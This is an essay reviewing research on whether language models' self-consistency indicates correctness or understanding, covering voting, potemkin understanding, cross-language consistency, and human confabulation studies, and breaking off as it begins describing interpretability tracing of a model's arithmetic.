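Agreement between witnesses is good evidence that they are right only if they are independent. If two strangers separately report the same number plate, they are probably right, because there are so many wrong plates they could have named. Fifty answers from one model are more like fifty police interviews with one witness, which won't correct his mistake if he misread the plate.

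Voting can therefore lower accuracy as well as raise it. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time. If no wrong answer comes up more than 5% of the time, the right answer will almost always win a vote of fifty samples. If the other 60% of responses all give the same wrong answer, that answer will usually win, and taking more samples makes this more likely.

In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) measured how well a model's agreement with itself predicts correctness on hard questions. Fifty-three graduate students each collected fifty answers per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, for a total of 265,000 answers. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, and AIME, a mathematics competition. The rank correlation between a model's agreement with itself and the correctness of its most common answer ranged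 from 0.20 to 0.59, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

On the science questions, the effect of strong agreement varied widely between models. The figures for the two Claude models come from a smaller check of 48 questions, with ten answers to each.

| Model | Commonest answer is right, all questions | Commonest answer is right when at least 80% of answers agree |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 52% |
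| GPT-4.1-mini | 52% | 64% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, told to reason step by step | 58% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58% | 64% |

GPT-4.1 agreed with itself this strongly on 77% of the questions, so its agreement was weak evidence that any one answer was right. Someone who trusted its consistent answers would have been wrong almost half the time. Claude Sonnet's agreement was much better evidence. Ding also found that agreement is useful for deciding when to stop sampling, even if it isn't trusted as a sign that the answer is right. Stopping as soon as the answers had settled took 60% fewer samples without making the votes less accurate.

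Some of the agreement between repeated answers was unrelated to the science. Ding shuffled the four options on 48 questions and asked them again. GPT-4.1's most common answer had the same content in all three orders for only 56% of the questions, and GPT-4.1-mini's for only 35%. Both models also chose option D too rarely, whatever it contained. Someone who believes an answer should pick it wherever it appears, so a model that gives the same letter fifty times may be doing so partly because it prefers some letters to others.

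### How often wrong answers coincide

Models that write out their reasoning before they answer might do better here, since they have a chance to catch a bad answer. This is hard to test by comparing different models, because a reasoning model usually also differs from others in its training and size. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, avoided this problem by using Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which let a user switch reasoning on or off without changing the model's weights.

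Althoubi measured how alike a model's wrong answers are with a collision index, the probability that two wrong answers drawn at random from those to the same problem are identical. If *n* answers are wrong and *n*ₐ of them give a particular wrong answer *a*, the index is

*C* = Σ *n*ₐ(*n*ₐ − 1) ÷ [*n*(*n* − 1)]

Suppose a model gives six wrong answers, four of them "12" and two of them "15". There are 6 × 5 = 30 ways to draw one wrong answer and then another. Both are "12" in 4 × 3 = 12 of these ways and "15" in 2 × 1 = 2, so the two answers match in 14 of the 30, and *C* is 14/30, or about 0.47. *C* would be 1 if all six answers were the same and 0 if all were different.

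Two sizes of Qwen3 answered every problem in five collections eight times, with reasoning on and off. In all ten comparisons, wrong answers to the same problem matched each other more often when reasoning was on. For the smaller model, the index rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on one set of mathematics problems and from 0.65 to 0.77 on GPQA Diamond. If reasoning made no difference and the comparisons were independent, the chance of all ten going this way would be 1 in 1,024. They are not fully independent, because they come from only two models.

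A model that reasons gets more problems right, so its remaining errors may come from harder problems. Althoubi checked this by keeping only problems on which the model made at least two errors both with and without reasoning. The index still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough problems left.

Although reasoning made errors harder to outvote, it didn't make voting much less useful overall, because it also left fewer errors. Averaged over the ten comparisons, fewer than half of a model's answers were right on 37% of the problems without reasoning, and on 14% with it. Althoubi also tried giving more weight to confident answers, but none of the 280 combinations of weighting method, model and problem set was reliably better than a plain vote.

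### A belief, a memorised falsehood or a habit

A model may repeat a wrong answer because it learned it from people who repeat it. *TruthfulQA* (2021), a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, calls such answers "imitative falsehoods" and argues that making models larger won't be enough to remove them. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) varied the form of the prompt, for instance by reordering the options, and compared errors on these questions with errors on medical exam questions. Models scored 25 to 30% on both sets, but their errors mostly changed on the medical questions and mostly stayed the same on the misconceptions, as we would expect if they had learned the misconceptions and were guessing about medicine.

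A model can learn a falsehood without believing it. If a model believes that people use only a tenth of their brains, it should also expect most brain injuries to be harmless. If it repeats the claim but doesn't expect this, it has memorised a sentence, and is closer to Mrs T than to the man who thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia.

Widely shared misconceptions also can't explain all the repeated errors. Tan and colleagues took the questions on which one model made self-consistent errors and found that a larger model from another company consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them. Ding found a higher rate of agreement. On the science questions that both GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got wrong, they chose the same wrong option 10 times out of 14 (71%), compared with the roughly 38% expected from their general preferences for certain letters. But Ding counted only questions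 that both models got wrong, while Tan's figure includes those the larger model answered correctly. Ding's questions also had only three wrong options each, and the answer key may have been wrong for a few questions.

A model can also repeat an answer out of habit, without holding a false belief. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) gives the example of a model that answers 7 about 60% of the time when a user asks for a random number from 1 to 10. The model isn't mistaken about a fact, since no number is the correct answer. Its answers are faulty because they are too consistent to be random.

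The temperature setting can produce the same effect. For example, a model might assign probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three one-word answers at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.2, the program raises each probability to the fifth power and rescales them to add up to 1, which gives the first answer a probability of about 0.92. At a temperature of zero, the first answer comes up every time. The model itself hasn't changed, so whether it seems to guess or to hold a firm opinion depends partly on the temperature the researcher chose.

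Training can narrow the choice in much the same way. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) put 22,267 factual questions to five base models and to the assistants that developers had made from them. They counted the wrong answers to which a model gave an average probability per word of at least 95%. The assistants gave 10 to 35 times as many of these as the base models. For Mistral-7B, the number rose from 97 to 1,366. They then sampled ten more answers to each question that an assistant had gotten wrong with this much confidence. For 68.4% of these errors, all ten answers repeated the same false name.

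Such errors were most common for fairly obscure subjects, and training a model to be a helpful assistant is unlikely to have taught it new falsehoods about so many of them. More probably, the base model had several candidate answers and the training made it settle on one. If so, this further training can make an invented answer look like a good-faith error on the test Shanahan and colleagues proposed.

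Huang and colleagues report that semantic entropy scored 0.78 on base models but only 0.51 on assistants. The lower score is hard to reconcile with the 0.79 from 2024, which also came from assistants. Huang and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7 instead of 1, which leaves less variation to detect, but this probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

Letting a model say "I don't know" gives some idea of how firmly it holds a repeated error. When Kim and colleagues told their models only to answer, for 36% of the errors no rewording or change of settings produced a correct answer and the model always sounded confident. When they added an instruction that allowed "I don't know", that share fell to 4%, and nearly all the rest became admissions of uncertainty. One admission among many attempts was enough to remove a question from the group, so the fall overstates the change. Still,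 people rarely give up a real belief because someone says they may. The models behaved more like the Americans who stopped giving opinions about a non-existent law once an interviewer asked whether they had an opinion.

### Whether reasoning makes an error reasoned

When reasoning leads a model to the same wrong answer across runs, at least two explanations are possible. The model may be applying the same mistaken rule each time, like the girl who always subtracted the smaller digit from the larger. Or it may invent the same answer early in each run and then build an argument for it.

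The results on mathematics problems give the first reading some support. A problem with a numerical answer has thousands of possible wrong answers, so two errors will rarely match by chance. If half of them do, they probably have a common cause, such as the same misreading of the problem. But with reasoning switched off, the smaller Qwen3's errors on the same problems matched 38% of the time, so reasoning can't have caused most of the matching.

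Reasoning may not even have made any error more stable. Suppose a model without reasoning gets a problem wrong six times out of eight, three times by the same misreading and three times by unrelated slips. The collision index is 6/30, or 0.2. Now suppose reasoning removes the slips, but the misreading still occurs three times out of eight. The three remaining errors are identical, so the index rises to 1. Althoubi's check with matched problems doesn't rule this out, because it compares the same problems but not the same kinds of error. Reading the written reasoning might rule it out, if it showed whether the matching wrong answers rest on the same false step.

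One of Althoubi's other results fits the second reading better. He combined six signs of confidence to predict whether an answer was right. When the smaller Qwen3 model answered without reasoning, a high probability for the words of the final answer counted towards a prediction that the answer was right, but when the model reasoned first, it counted against. Althoubi suggests that the reasoning has already settled the answer by the time the model writes it, so the probability measures how firmly the model is committed to the answer, whether or not the reasoning was sound. The larger model showed no such reversal.

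It also matters where the repetition starts. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that lets a model reason for a while, then splits the run into several copies and questions each one separately. The study found that a model's apparent beliefs change considerably as it reasons, so it can be useful to distinguish the beliefs of one run from those of the model. In twenty questions, for example, if the chatbot had written down its object in a hidden note at the start, every regenerated ending would name that object, though a new game might begin with a different one. Similarly, a reasoning model may reach a conclusion that governs the rest of one conversation and never reach it again. Such a conclusion would resemble one of Piaget's liberated convictions, which a child works out on the spot and may not hold next week.

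Repeating a question can't show whether the answer shapes the model's other answers. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore defines stability by how well a belief holds up across the model's related beliefs. In 83.3% of the combinations of model and subject, when a user repeatedly challenged the model, its belief in less stable statements shifted further on average than its belief in more stable statements it had given the same probability. So related questions can reveal differences between beliefs that a model holds with equal confidence. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reports that many errors remain even when the model answers the relevant factual questions correctly one at a time.

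One of the medical questions that Ganesh and colleagues used could be followed up in this way. It describes a pregnant woman with signs of Lyme disease, and Llama 3 8B Instruct chose tetracycline regardless of the order of the options. Tetracycline has known risks in pregnancy, so a researcher could ask the model separately whether a pregnant woman may take it. If the model answers yes, its choice follows from a false belief about the drug, or from something that works like one. If it answers no, it has the information that should have ruled out tetracycline, and choosing the drug every time isn't evidence that it believes the drug is safe.

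## A model that explains a rhyme scheme and cannot follow it

When researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4o what an ABAB rhyme scheme is, it correctly explained that the first line must rhyme with the third and the second with the fourth. When they asked for verse that followed the scheme, it put "out" and "soft" where two rhyming words belonged. They then asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", and it said no. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that no human would give this combination of answers.

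Mrs T, too, could still say a correct sentence that she couldn't use. But GPT-4o could use the concept of rhyme well enough to reject its own verse, so a simple lack of knowledge doesn't explain the failure. Mancoridis and colleagues call this kind of failure a "potemkin", after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

### Why a short exam works on people

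An exam contains only a few of the thousands of questions that an examiner could ask about a subject. Mancoridis and colleagues think this is enough to test people's understanding because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. For example, a woman who thinks that the three lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will define a haiku wrongly, make the same mistake in every haiku she writes, and reject real ones. This is a reasoned error, and an examiner who spots it can predict her next mistake, as with the girl who always subtracted the smaller digit from the larger.

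To make the idea precise, they define an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that sorts every relevant text into valid (1) or invalid (0). Let *c* be the correct interpretation and *H* the set of interpretations that people actually have. A "keystone" is a smallest set of questions that only people with the correct interpretation can all get right:

if *f* is in *H*, and *f*(*x*) = *c*(*x*) for every question *x* in the keystone, then *f* = *c*

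Suppose that people have only three ideas of a haiku: the correct one, the 5-8-5 one, and "any short poem of three lines". Then a single question is a keystone, because only somebody with the correct idea will say that a poem of 5, 8 and 5 syllables is not a haiku. But a program that answered no to everything would also pass, because the test relies on nobody believing that no poem is a haiku.

A model has "potemkin understanding" if it answers the keystone questions correctly but still misinterprets the concept somewhere, and each question it gets wrong is a potemkin. An exam written for people is therefore a sound test of a model only if the model can't misunderstand the concept in ways that people never do. This reasoning is valid, but it assumes that any person who passes the exam understands the concept.

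### Defining and using 32 concepts

Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as their keystones. They chose 12 literary techniques, 9 concepts from game theory (the mathematics of strategic choice) and 11 psychological biases, and had seven models define each one. They judged 94.2% of the 224 definitions correct. Whenever a model had defined a concept correctly, they tested whether it could use it in three ways:

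- *Classifying.* The model decides whether something is an example of the concept, such as whether two words are a slant rhyme (a near rhyme) or whether the writer of an online post shows a certain bias.
- *Generating.* It produces an example that meets extra conditions. One prompt might ask for an example that involves friendship, uses dialogue and includes the word "gravity".
- *Editing.* It changes something so that it becomes an example or stops being one, for instance by completing a haiku with a missing part.

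The "potemkin rate", roughly the share of these questions that a model got wrong, was 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 for each of the other two tasks. A coin toss would get half of the classifications right, so the researchers doubled the error rate for that task to make 1 stand for chance. This means the models classified about 27% of the examples wrongly. The researchers did not double the other two rates, so 0.40 means that 40% of the answers were wrong. Classifying therefore had the fewest errors, even though its potemkin rate was the highest.

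Some of the detailed results rest on very few answers. Gemini 2.0 Flash failed every generation task in game theory, but there were at most nine such tasks, one for each concept.

### Whether people would do better

Nobody gave these tasks to people for comparison. Mancoridis and colleagues respond to the concern that the tasks were too hard by listing mistakes that they think someone who understood the concept would not make. They selected these examples for that purpose, so they show that some of the failures are strange, but not how many are.

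Several of the tasks look hard for people too. A Shakespearean sonnet has 14 lines, a fixed rhyme scheme and a strict metre, and many people who can define one would fail to write one, especially with three extra conditions. In game theory, a model might have to invent a table of nine outcomes, with no number repeated, in which exactly four could not be improved for one player without hurting the other. A majority vote of three psychologists decided the correct answers for the online posts, so even the experts may not always have agreed.

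A comparison with people would put the error rates in perspective and also test whether the definition of a sonnet is a keystone. If people who can define a sonnet often can't write one, then it is not, and a model that fails in the same way has not produced a potemkin in the researchers' sense. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, similarly argues that students pass exams by memorising definitions and standard types of problem, without understanding much.

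Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They concede that we might not trust a student who recites the quadratic formula until she has used it a few times. So they simulated stricter keystones, which required a correct definition and several correct classifications, and checked whether the models then got ten more classifications right. This helped only modestly. But getting all ten right is a demanding standard, since someone with 95% accuracy would do it only about 60% of the time.

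A model may also understand a term less well than its own definition of it suggests. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested whether models could spot definitions that the researchers had falsified. No model found the fault in 69 of them, and 62 of those faults were structural, often a missing condition. One falsified definition says that a standby component takes over "when a failure occurs" but omits that the failure must be in the main component. Sometimes a model noted a possible problem in its written reasoning and accepted the definition anyway, much as GPT-4o had used words it could tell didn't rhyme.

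### Judging one's own examples

A model that misuses a concept may have a consistent misconception, like the woman with the 5-8-5 haikus, or it may treat the concept differently from one question to the next. To tell these apart, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models produce five examples and five non-examples of each concept. They then showed each model its own answers in a new conversation and asked whether each answer was an example of the concept.

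The woman would get a perfect score on this test, since she would approve all of her faulty haikus. Approving everything would not earn a model a perfect score, because half of the items were supposed to be non-examples. The researchers again doubled the rate of disagreement, so an "incoherence" of 0 means a model always agreed with itself and 1 means it did no better than chance. The table gives the undoubled rate for classifying and both the doubled and undoubled rates for incoherence. The researchers did not test the two small reasoning models, o1-mini and o3-mini, on using the concepts.

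| Model | Classified wrongly | Generated wrongly | Edited wrongly | Incoherence (share of own items it disagreed about) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% | 0.64 (32%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% | 0.61 (31%) |
| Llama 3.3 | 29% | 43% | 36% | 0.19 (10%) |
| o1-mini | not tested | not tested | not tested | 0.16 (8%) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 38% | 36% | 0.13 (7%) |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% | 0.13 (7%) |
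| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% | 0.09 (5%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% | 0.04 (2%) |
| o3-mini | not tested | not tested | not tested | 0.03 (2%) |

Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that the models' misunderstandings are partly incoherent. This is convincing for GPT-4o and for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which agreed with its own game-theory items no more often than chance. It is much less convincing for DeepSeek-R1, which was almost always consistent but got half of its edits wrong. Its errors might come from stable misconceptions, but a model that chooses its own examples can choose easy ones, and consistency on those would not show how it would judge harder cases. To find a stable misconception, researchers would have to check whether the model's wrong answers follow a rule.

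In a second, automatic test, each model wrote and answered five new questions related to an exam question it had got right, then graded its answers. The model also wrote a slightly wrong version of each answer, which it was supposed to mark as incorrect. The average rate of disagreement was 31%, or 0.62 after doubling. In one case, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to name the relationship between two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers. It correctly answered "third cousins", then failed to accept that answer when grading it.

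The researchers regard this rate as a lower bound, because a model that misunderstands something may also approve its own mistakes. But they told the models to accept an answer only if it was completely correct, including the reasoning, so a model could reject an answer over a minor flaw even if it understood the concept. The two tests also rank the models very differently. Claude had the lowest rate of disagreement on the second test and Gemini 2.0 Flash the highest, although Gemini had been far more coherent on the first. If both tests measured how coherently a model understands concepts in general, they should rank the models more similarly.

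*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) interprets the rhyme example differently. In people, the abilities to explain, do and judge something usually develop together, so one is good evidence of the others. In a model, each ability may be real but poorly connected to the rest. This seems to describe GPT-4o's three answers better than "illusion of understanding" does, since two of the three were correct. The paper adds that we can't tell from behaviour alone whether the mechanism for rhyming was missing, unused, misapplied or overridden by something else.

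A model's tendency to favor likely text could override it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden sentence was probable, but only 13% when it was improbable. Reasoning models do much better but show the same tendency. GPT-4o may likewise have chosen a word that fit the meaning of the line over one that rhymed. If so, its failure resembles that of a student who puts Moses on the ark despite knowing that it was Noah.

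### Consistent models and medical mistakes

Many systems now have a model write something and then check it, as when a programming assistant reviews its own code. A model that agrees with itself should be easier to use in such a system, and Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested whether it is also more reliable. They measured generator-evaluator consistency in ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Their 12 tests are of three kinds:

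- The model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, then has to solve it.
- It gives a right answer with deliberately bad reasons, then judges whether the reasons are bad.
- It lists examples or properties of a concept, then judges whether they all fit.

The models went through 3,951 such trials, covering 491 concepts. Because guessing would succeed more often on some tests than on others, the researchers adjusted each score:

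score = (rate of agreement − rate expected by chance) ÷ (1 − rate expected by chance)

If there are five options, the chance rate is 0.2, so a model that agrees with itself 60% of the time scores 0.4 ÷ 0.8, or 0.5. On average, the models scored 0.89 when judging their own valid examples. When they had to identify the reasons they had deliberately left incomplete, they scored −0.08, slightly worse than chance.

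Mancoridis and Hitzig then compared these scores with how often models repeated known medical mistakes. They took the mistakes from *MedMistakes*, a collection presented in *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (2025). To build it, some language models played doctors and patients, others looked for the doctors' mistakes, and medical experts validated the mistakes found. In one case, a patient with heart disease reports chest tightness and asks whether it is just anxiety. The model answers that anxiety is likely and lists some warning signs, when it should have given urgent safety instructions first.

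For each model and each of 49 medical concepts, the researchers calculated what share of the related mistakes the model repeated. They controlled for how well it answered exam questions about the same concept, which it got right 90% of the time on average:

expected share of mistakes = logistic(*b*₀ + *b*₁ × exam accuracy + *b*₂ × consistency)

The logistic function turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The estimate for *b*₂ was 1.116, so more consistent models repeated more mistakes. For example, if a model repeated half of the mistakes, we would expect another with the same exam accuracy and a consistency score 0.2 higher to repeat about 56%. Mancoridis and Hitzig call this the "consistency dilemma", because the models that are easier to build into a system also seem more prone to known mistakes.

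This could happen for the same reason that the woman with the 5-8-5 haikus approves every faulty one: she writes and checks them with the same wrong idea. A model with a settled but wrong idea of when chest pain is urgent could give bad advice and then approve it. If this were the whole explanation, though, we might expect each model to repeat more mistakes on the concepts it handles most consistently. Mancoridis and Hitzig found no clear sign of that. When they compared concepts within each model, *b*₂ fell to 0.147, which could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.66).

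The result therefore comes from differences between only ten models. According to one appendix, Gemini 3 Pro dropped out of the medical part, which would leave nine. The 440 combinations of model and concept in the analysis are not independent pieces of evidence. If the analysis treats the models as independent of one another, but not the answers of a single model, the *p*-value rises from less than one in a million to 0.036. If it also leaves out the test about incomplete reasons, the *p*-value rises to 0.236, and the link is no longer statistically significant.

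That test is also hard to fit into the explanation. A model scores well on it by recognising that its reasons are incomplete. Mancoridis and Hitzig point out that many of the medical mistakes are omissions, which resemble incomplete reasons, so we would expect high scorers to leave out less when advising patients. Instead, the test strengthens the link between high scores and more mistakes.

With so few models, some other trait that correlates with consistency could explain the result, such as a tendency to say yes. In all ten tests that end in a yes-or-no judgement, "yes" counts as agreement, so a model that always said yes would get a perfect score on each of them. Such a model might also agree too readily with a patient who suggests that chest tightness is only anxiety. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not fully separated consistency from this tendency. The choice of mistakes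 may also matter, because the collection's makers first tried the cases out on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two of the models in the comparison.

So the study is only weak evidence that consistency makes a model less safe, but it is better evidence that developers can't assume consistency makes a model safer and pick the most consistent model as the most reliable one.

### Predicting an answer from nearby facts

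In *Unpacking Large Language Models with Conceptual Consistency*, Sahu, Cogswell and colleagues (2022) asked whether a model that answers yes to "Are mountains tall?" knows what a mountain is. They reasoned that we understand other people partly by predicting their answers from what else they know. Someone who knows about mountains and tree lines will probably know whether a mountain's peak usually rises above the tree line, and someone who has never heard of tree lines probably won't.

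They took commonsense questions and searched ConceptNet, a database of simple facts such as "books are used for school", for facts about the same concepts. These facts didn't have to prove the answer. For the question about peaks, the facts might include "trees grow on mountains" and "mountains can have tundra".

Some of the smaller models answered yes to almost any question about such facts, so Sahu and colleagues paired each fact with a false statement and averaged the model's accuracy on the two kinds. A model that always answers yes gets all the facts right and all the false statements wrong, so it scores 0.5. They then used this score to predict whether the model would answer the main question correctly, and called the success of these predictions "conceptual consistency".

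Across ten models with up to 66 billion parameters, knowledge of the background facts was "somewhat predictive" of a correct answer, and generally more so in larger models. But the measure used, average precision, tends to be higher for any model that gets more answers right. If a model answers 60% of the questions correctly, even random predictions of which answers are correct will score about 0.6. Some of the apparent gain in consistency may therefore reflect the larger models' greater accuracy.

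This form of consistency also differs from understanding, because a model that knows neither the facts nor the answers is as predictable as one that knows both. The measure is more useful for finding exceptions, such as a model that, like Mrs T, gives a right answer but knows almost nothing else about the subject.

### The same mistake in two languages

Kripke's Pierre contradicted himself about London because he didn't know that "Londres" was the same city. In *Separating form and meaning*, Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2023) designed a test of "multisense consistency" that rules out this explanation for a model's contradictions. The model answers a question, translates the question into another language, and then answers its own translation. If it understands what the words mean and translates well, its two answers should agree.

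The test is based on the philosopher Gottlob Frege's distinction between the thing an expression refers to and its "sense", the way it presents that thing. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus but present it differently. ChatGPT judged whether pairs of English sentences had the same meaning, then judged its own translations of those pairs. The two sets of judgements agreed 84% of the time for German and 76% for Chinese.

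*From Form(s) to Meaning* (Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes, 2024) extended the test to simple facts, more languages and English paraphrases. On questions about Olympic downhill medals, GPT-3.5 gave the same answer to a question and to its own English paraphrase of that question only 61.5% of the time. When it answered the original question twice, its answers matched 88.9% of the time, so randomness explains only part of the inconsistency. In almost all mismatches, it named two different athletes, usually people who had won another medal in the same event or had won a different competition. Translation quality explained little of the inconsistency.

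Ohmer and colleagues argue that consistent wrong answers are better evidence of a shared representation than consistent right ones, and their argument applies well beyond translation. Suppose a model gives Rabat as the capital of Morocco in both English and German. It may use one idea of Morocco in both languages, or it may have learned the right answer separately from English and German texts. If it answers Marrakesh in both languages, separate learning is a less likely explanation, because both sets of texts would have had to contain the same error.

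As an invented example, suppose a model is right 80% of the time in each of two languages. If it uses one shared representation, its answers always match. If it learned each language's answers separately, both answers are right 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and both are wrong 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. Suppose one in ten of these double errors happen to match.

| What we observe | Chance with a shared representation | Chance with separate learning | How many times likelier with a shared one |
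|---|---|---|---|
| The same right answer | 80% | 64% | 1.25 |
| The same wrong answer | 20% | 0.4% | 50 |

The advantage shrinks when wrong answers can match for other reasons. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so two errors always match and the last figure falls from 50 to 5. Popular misconceptions have a similar effect, since people may repeat them in both languages. If the two wrong answers matched nine times in ten, the figure would be about 5.6.

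GPT-3.5 was more consistent across languages and paraphrases when its original answer was right than when it was wrong, and this gap was larger than when it answered the same question twice. By the argument above, this suggests that it had learned some of its right answers separately for each form of the question. There was also more direct evidence, such as its accuracy on questions about Dutch writers, which was almost four percentage points higher in Dutch than its average across the five languages. Ohmer and colleagues note that their test mainly gives negative evidence, because a model that passes may still have mastered each language separately. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so the figures don't describe current models.

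The concepts that Mancoridis and colleagues left out are worth another look for the same reason. The models they tested gave about 13 wrong definitions, and they didn't count how the models used those concepts, because a potemkin requires a correct definition. A model that defines a haiku correctly and writes a correct one may have learned the two things separately. But if it defined a haiku as 5-8-5, wrote haikus of that length and rejected real ones, the three mistakes would be hard to explain without a single wrong idea behind them.

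## A split-brain patient's shovel and a language model's sum

Consistent answers can point to a single idea behind them. But a speaker's explanation of his own behaviour can fit everything else he says and still be wrong about the cause. The neuroscientists Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux found an example in the 1970s in their patient P.S., a teenager with severe epilepsy. Surgeons had cut the main bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of his brain to stop seizures from spreading.

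After this operation, an experimenter can show a picture to only one half of the brain. Each hemisphere receives visual information from the opposite side of the point a person is looking at. If the picture appears on one side for only a fraction of a second, the patient has no time to move his eyes, so the information stays in one hemisphere. Each hemisphere also mainly controls the opposite hand, but in P.S., as in most people, only the left hemisphere could produce speech.

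Gazzaniga and LeDoux showed a chicken's claw to P.S.'s left hemisphere and a snow scene to his right. They asked him to point to matching pictures in a row that he could see in full. He pointed to a chicken with his right hand and to a shovel, which matched the snow scene, with his left. When they asked him why, P.S. said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

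This answer passes both tests of consistency, because its two halves agree and chicken sheds do need cleaning. According to Gazzaniga and LeDoux, P.S. offered it as a fact, not a guess. Further questions about chickens or shovels would not have exposed the error. The researchers knew the answer was wrong only because they had shown him the snow.

P.S.'s speaking hemisphere had seen a claw, a chicken and his own hand on a shovel, and the chicken shed is a reasonable guess at what connects them. His mistake was to present the guess as his reason for choosing the shovel. It is unclear whether this was confabulation by Hirstein's definition, which requires that the speaker should have known his thought was ill-grounded. P.S.'s speaking hemisphere had no evidence against the story, though perhaps he should have remembered that surgeons had divided his brain and been more careful.

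*A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation* defines confabulation in a way that fits the case better. It counts an apparent memory as a confabulation if the memory doesn't depend in the right way on what the person experienced earlier, whether or not it is true, justified or coherent. The same idea can be applied to explanations. If P.S.'s right hemisphere had seen a beach, his left hand might have chosen a bucket, and he might have said that the bucket was for feeding the chickens. His explanation depended on the claw and on what his hand chose, but not on the picture that had prompted the choice.

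### Defending a photograph they did not choose

People with undivided brains can make a similar mistake. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues at Lund University in Sweden published an experiment in which 120 volunteers looked at pairs of photographs of women's faces and pointed to the one they found more attractive. The experimenter slid the chosen photograph across the table, face down, and on some trials asked the volunteer to pick it up and explain the choice. Each volunteer saw 15 pairs. For three of them, the experimenter had hidden a copy of the other face behind each photograph, and he used a card trick to hand over the face the volunteer had rejected.

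Volunteers noticed the swap at once on about 13% of these trials. Counting suspicions they mentioned afterwards, they detected no more than 26% of the swaps. They noticed the swap more often when they could look at the faces for as long as they liked than when they had two or five seconds, but the similarity of the two faces made no clear difference. Johansson and Hall call this failure to notice "choice blindness".

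They then compared the reasons volunteers gave for faces they had chosen with the reasons they gave for faces they had rejected. Raters who didn't know which reasons were which scored them for emotion, detail and certainty, and found no reliable difference. Some of the reasons couldn't have been the real ones. One man said he preferred blondes, although he had chosen a dark-haired woman, and another volunteer mentioned liking earrings, although only the rejected woman wore them.

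The lack of a difference also casts some doubt on the reasons people gave when nobody had tricked them. Perhaps they too looked at the photograph in their hand and named something they liked about it. But three ratings are a crude measure. True and invented reasons for liking a face will both mention eyes, hair and smiles, so they could sound alike even if people usually know why they choose.

Some volunteers may have noticed the swap and kept quiet out of politeness. The researchers questioned them afterwards with increasingly obvious hints, and most seemed surprised to learn of the trick. Of those who had noticed nothing, 84% said they would notice such a swap, which they would be unlikely to say if they were covering up for the experimenter.

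The objection that the choices didn't matter is harder to answer. Someone who finds two faces about equally attractive has little to remember. And a person who says "she has kind eyes" about a photograph may be describing, perhaps accurately, what is attractive about it rather than explaining how they chose it. But this doesn't account for the answer given by the man who preferred blondes.

Hall, Johansson and colleagues later repeated the trick in a supermarket, where shoppers tasted two jams or two teas, unknowingly tasted the rejected one again, and explained why they preferred it. The shoppers noticed no more than a third of the swaps, even between cinnamon-apple and grapefruit jam. Before the 2010 Swedish election, the team secretly changed people's answers to a questionnaire about policies that divided the two main political blocs. Participants corrected at most 22% of the changed answers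 and argued for many of the rest. Presumably most voters care more about taxes than about a stranger's face, though they may never have thought about some of the policies.

Another replication suggests that people have better access to their choices than these figures imply. In 2013 Claire Petitmengin and colleagues in France repeated the experiment with photographs, but for some choices an interviewer first helped the volunteer go back over the moment of choosing, step by step. Volunteers detected 80% of the swaps with this help and 33% without it. The interview may have revived their actual reasons, or it may only have refreshed their memory of the face. Either way, people who are simply asked why they chose something can answer fluently even when they could have given a better answer.

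### Two paths to 95

Johansson and Hall had to swap the photographs because they couldn't watch the decision being made. Researchers who study a language model can record all of its internal activity, though they still have to work out what it means. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024. They asked it to add 36 and 59 and answer in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it had got there, it described the method children learn at school. By its account, it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, "carried the 1", and added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9.

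To find out what the model had actually done, the team traced the calculation in several steps:

1. A single artificial neuron in a language model usually responds to many unrelated things. The team therefore trained a replacement for the neurons, made up of 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and many of them stand for something a person can recognise, such as a number ending in 9.
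2. They worked out what each feature responds to by looking at what makes it active. For addition, they used all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.
3. They calculated how much each active feature contributed to the others and to the answer.
4. They removed the features that contributed little, grouped similar ones by hand, and drew the rest as a diagram.

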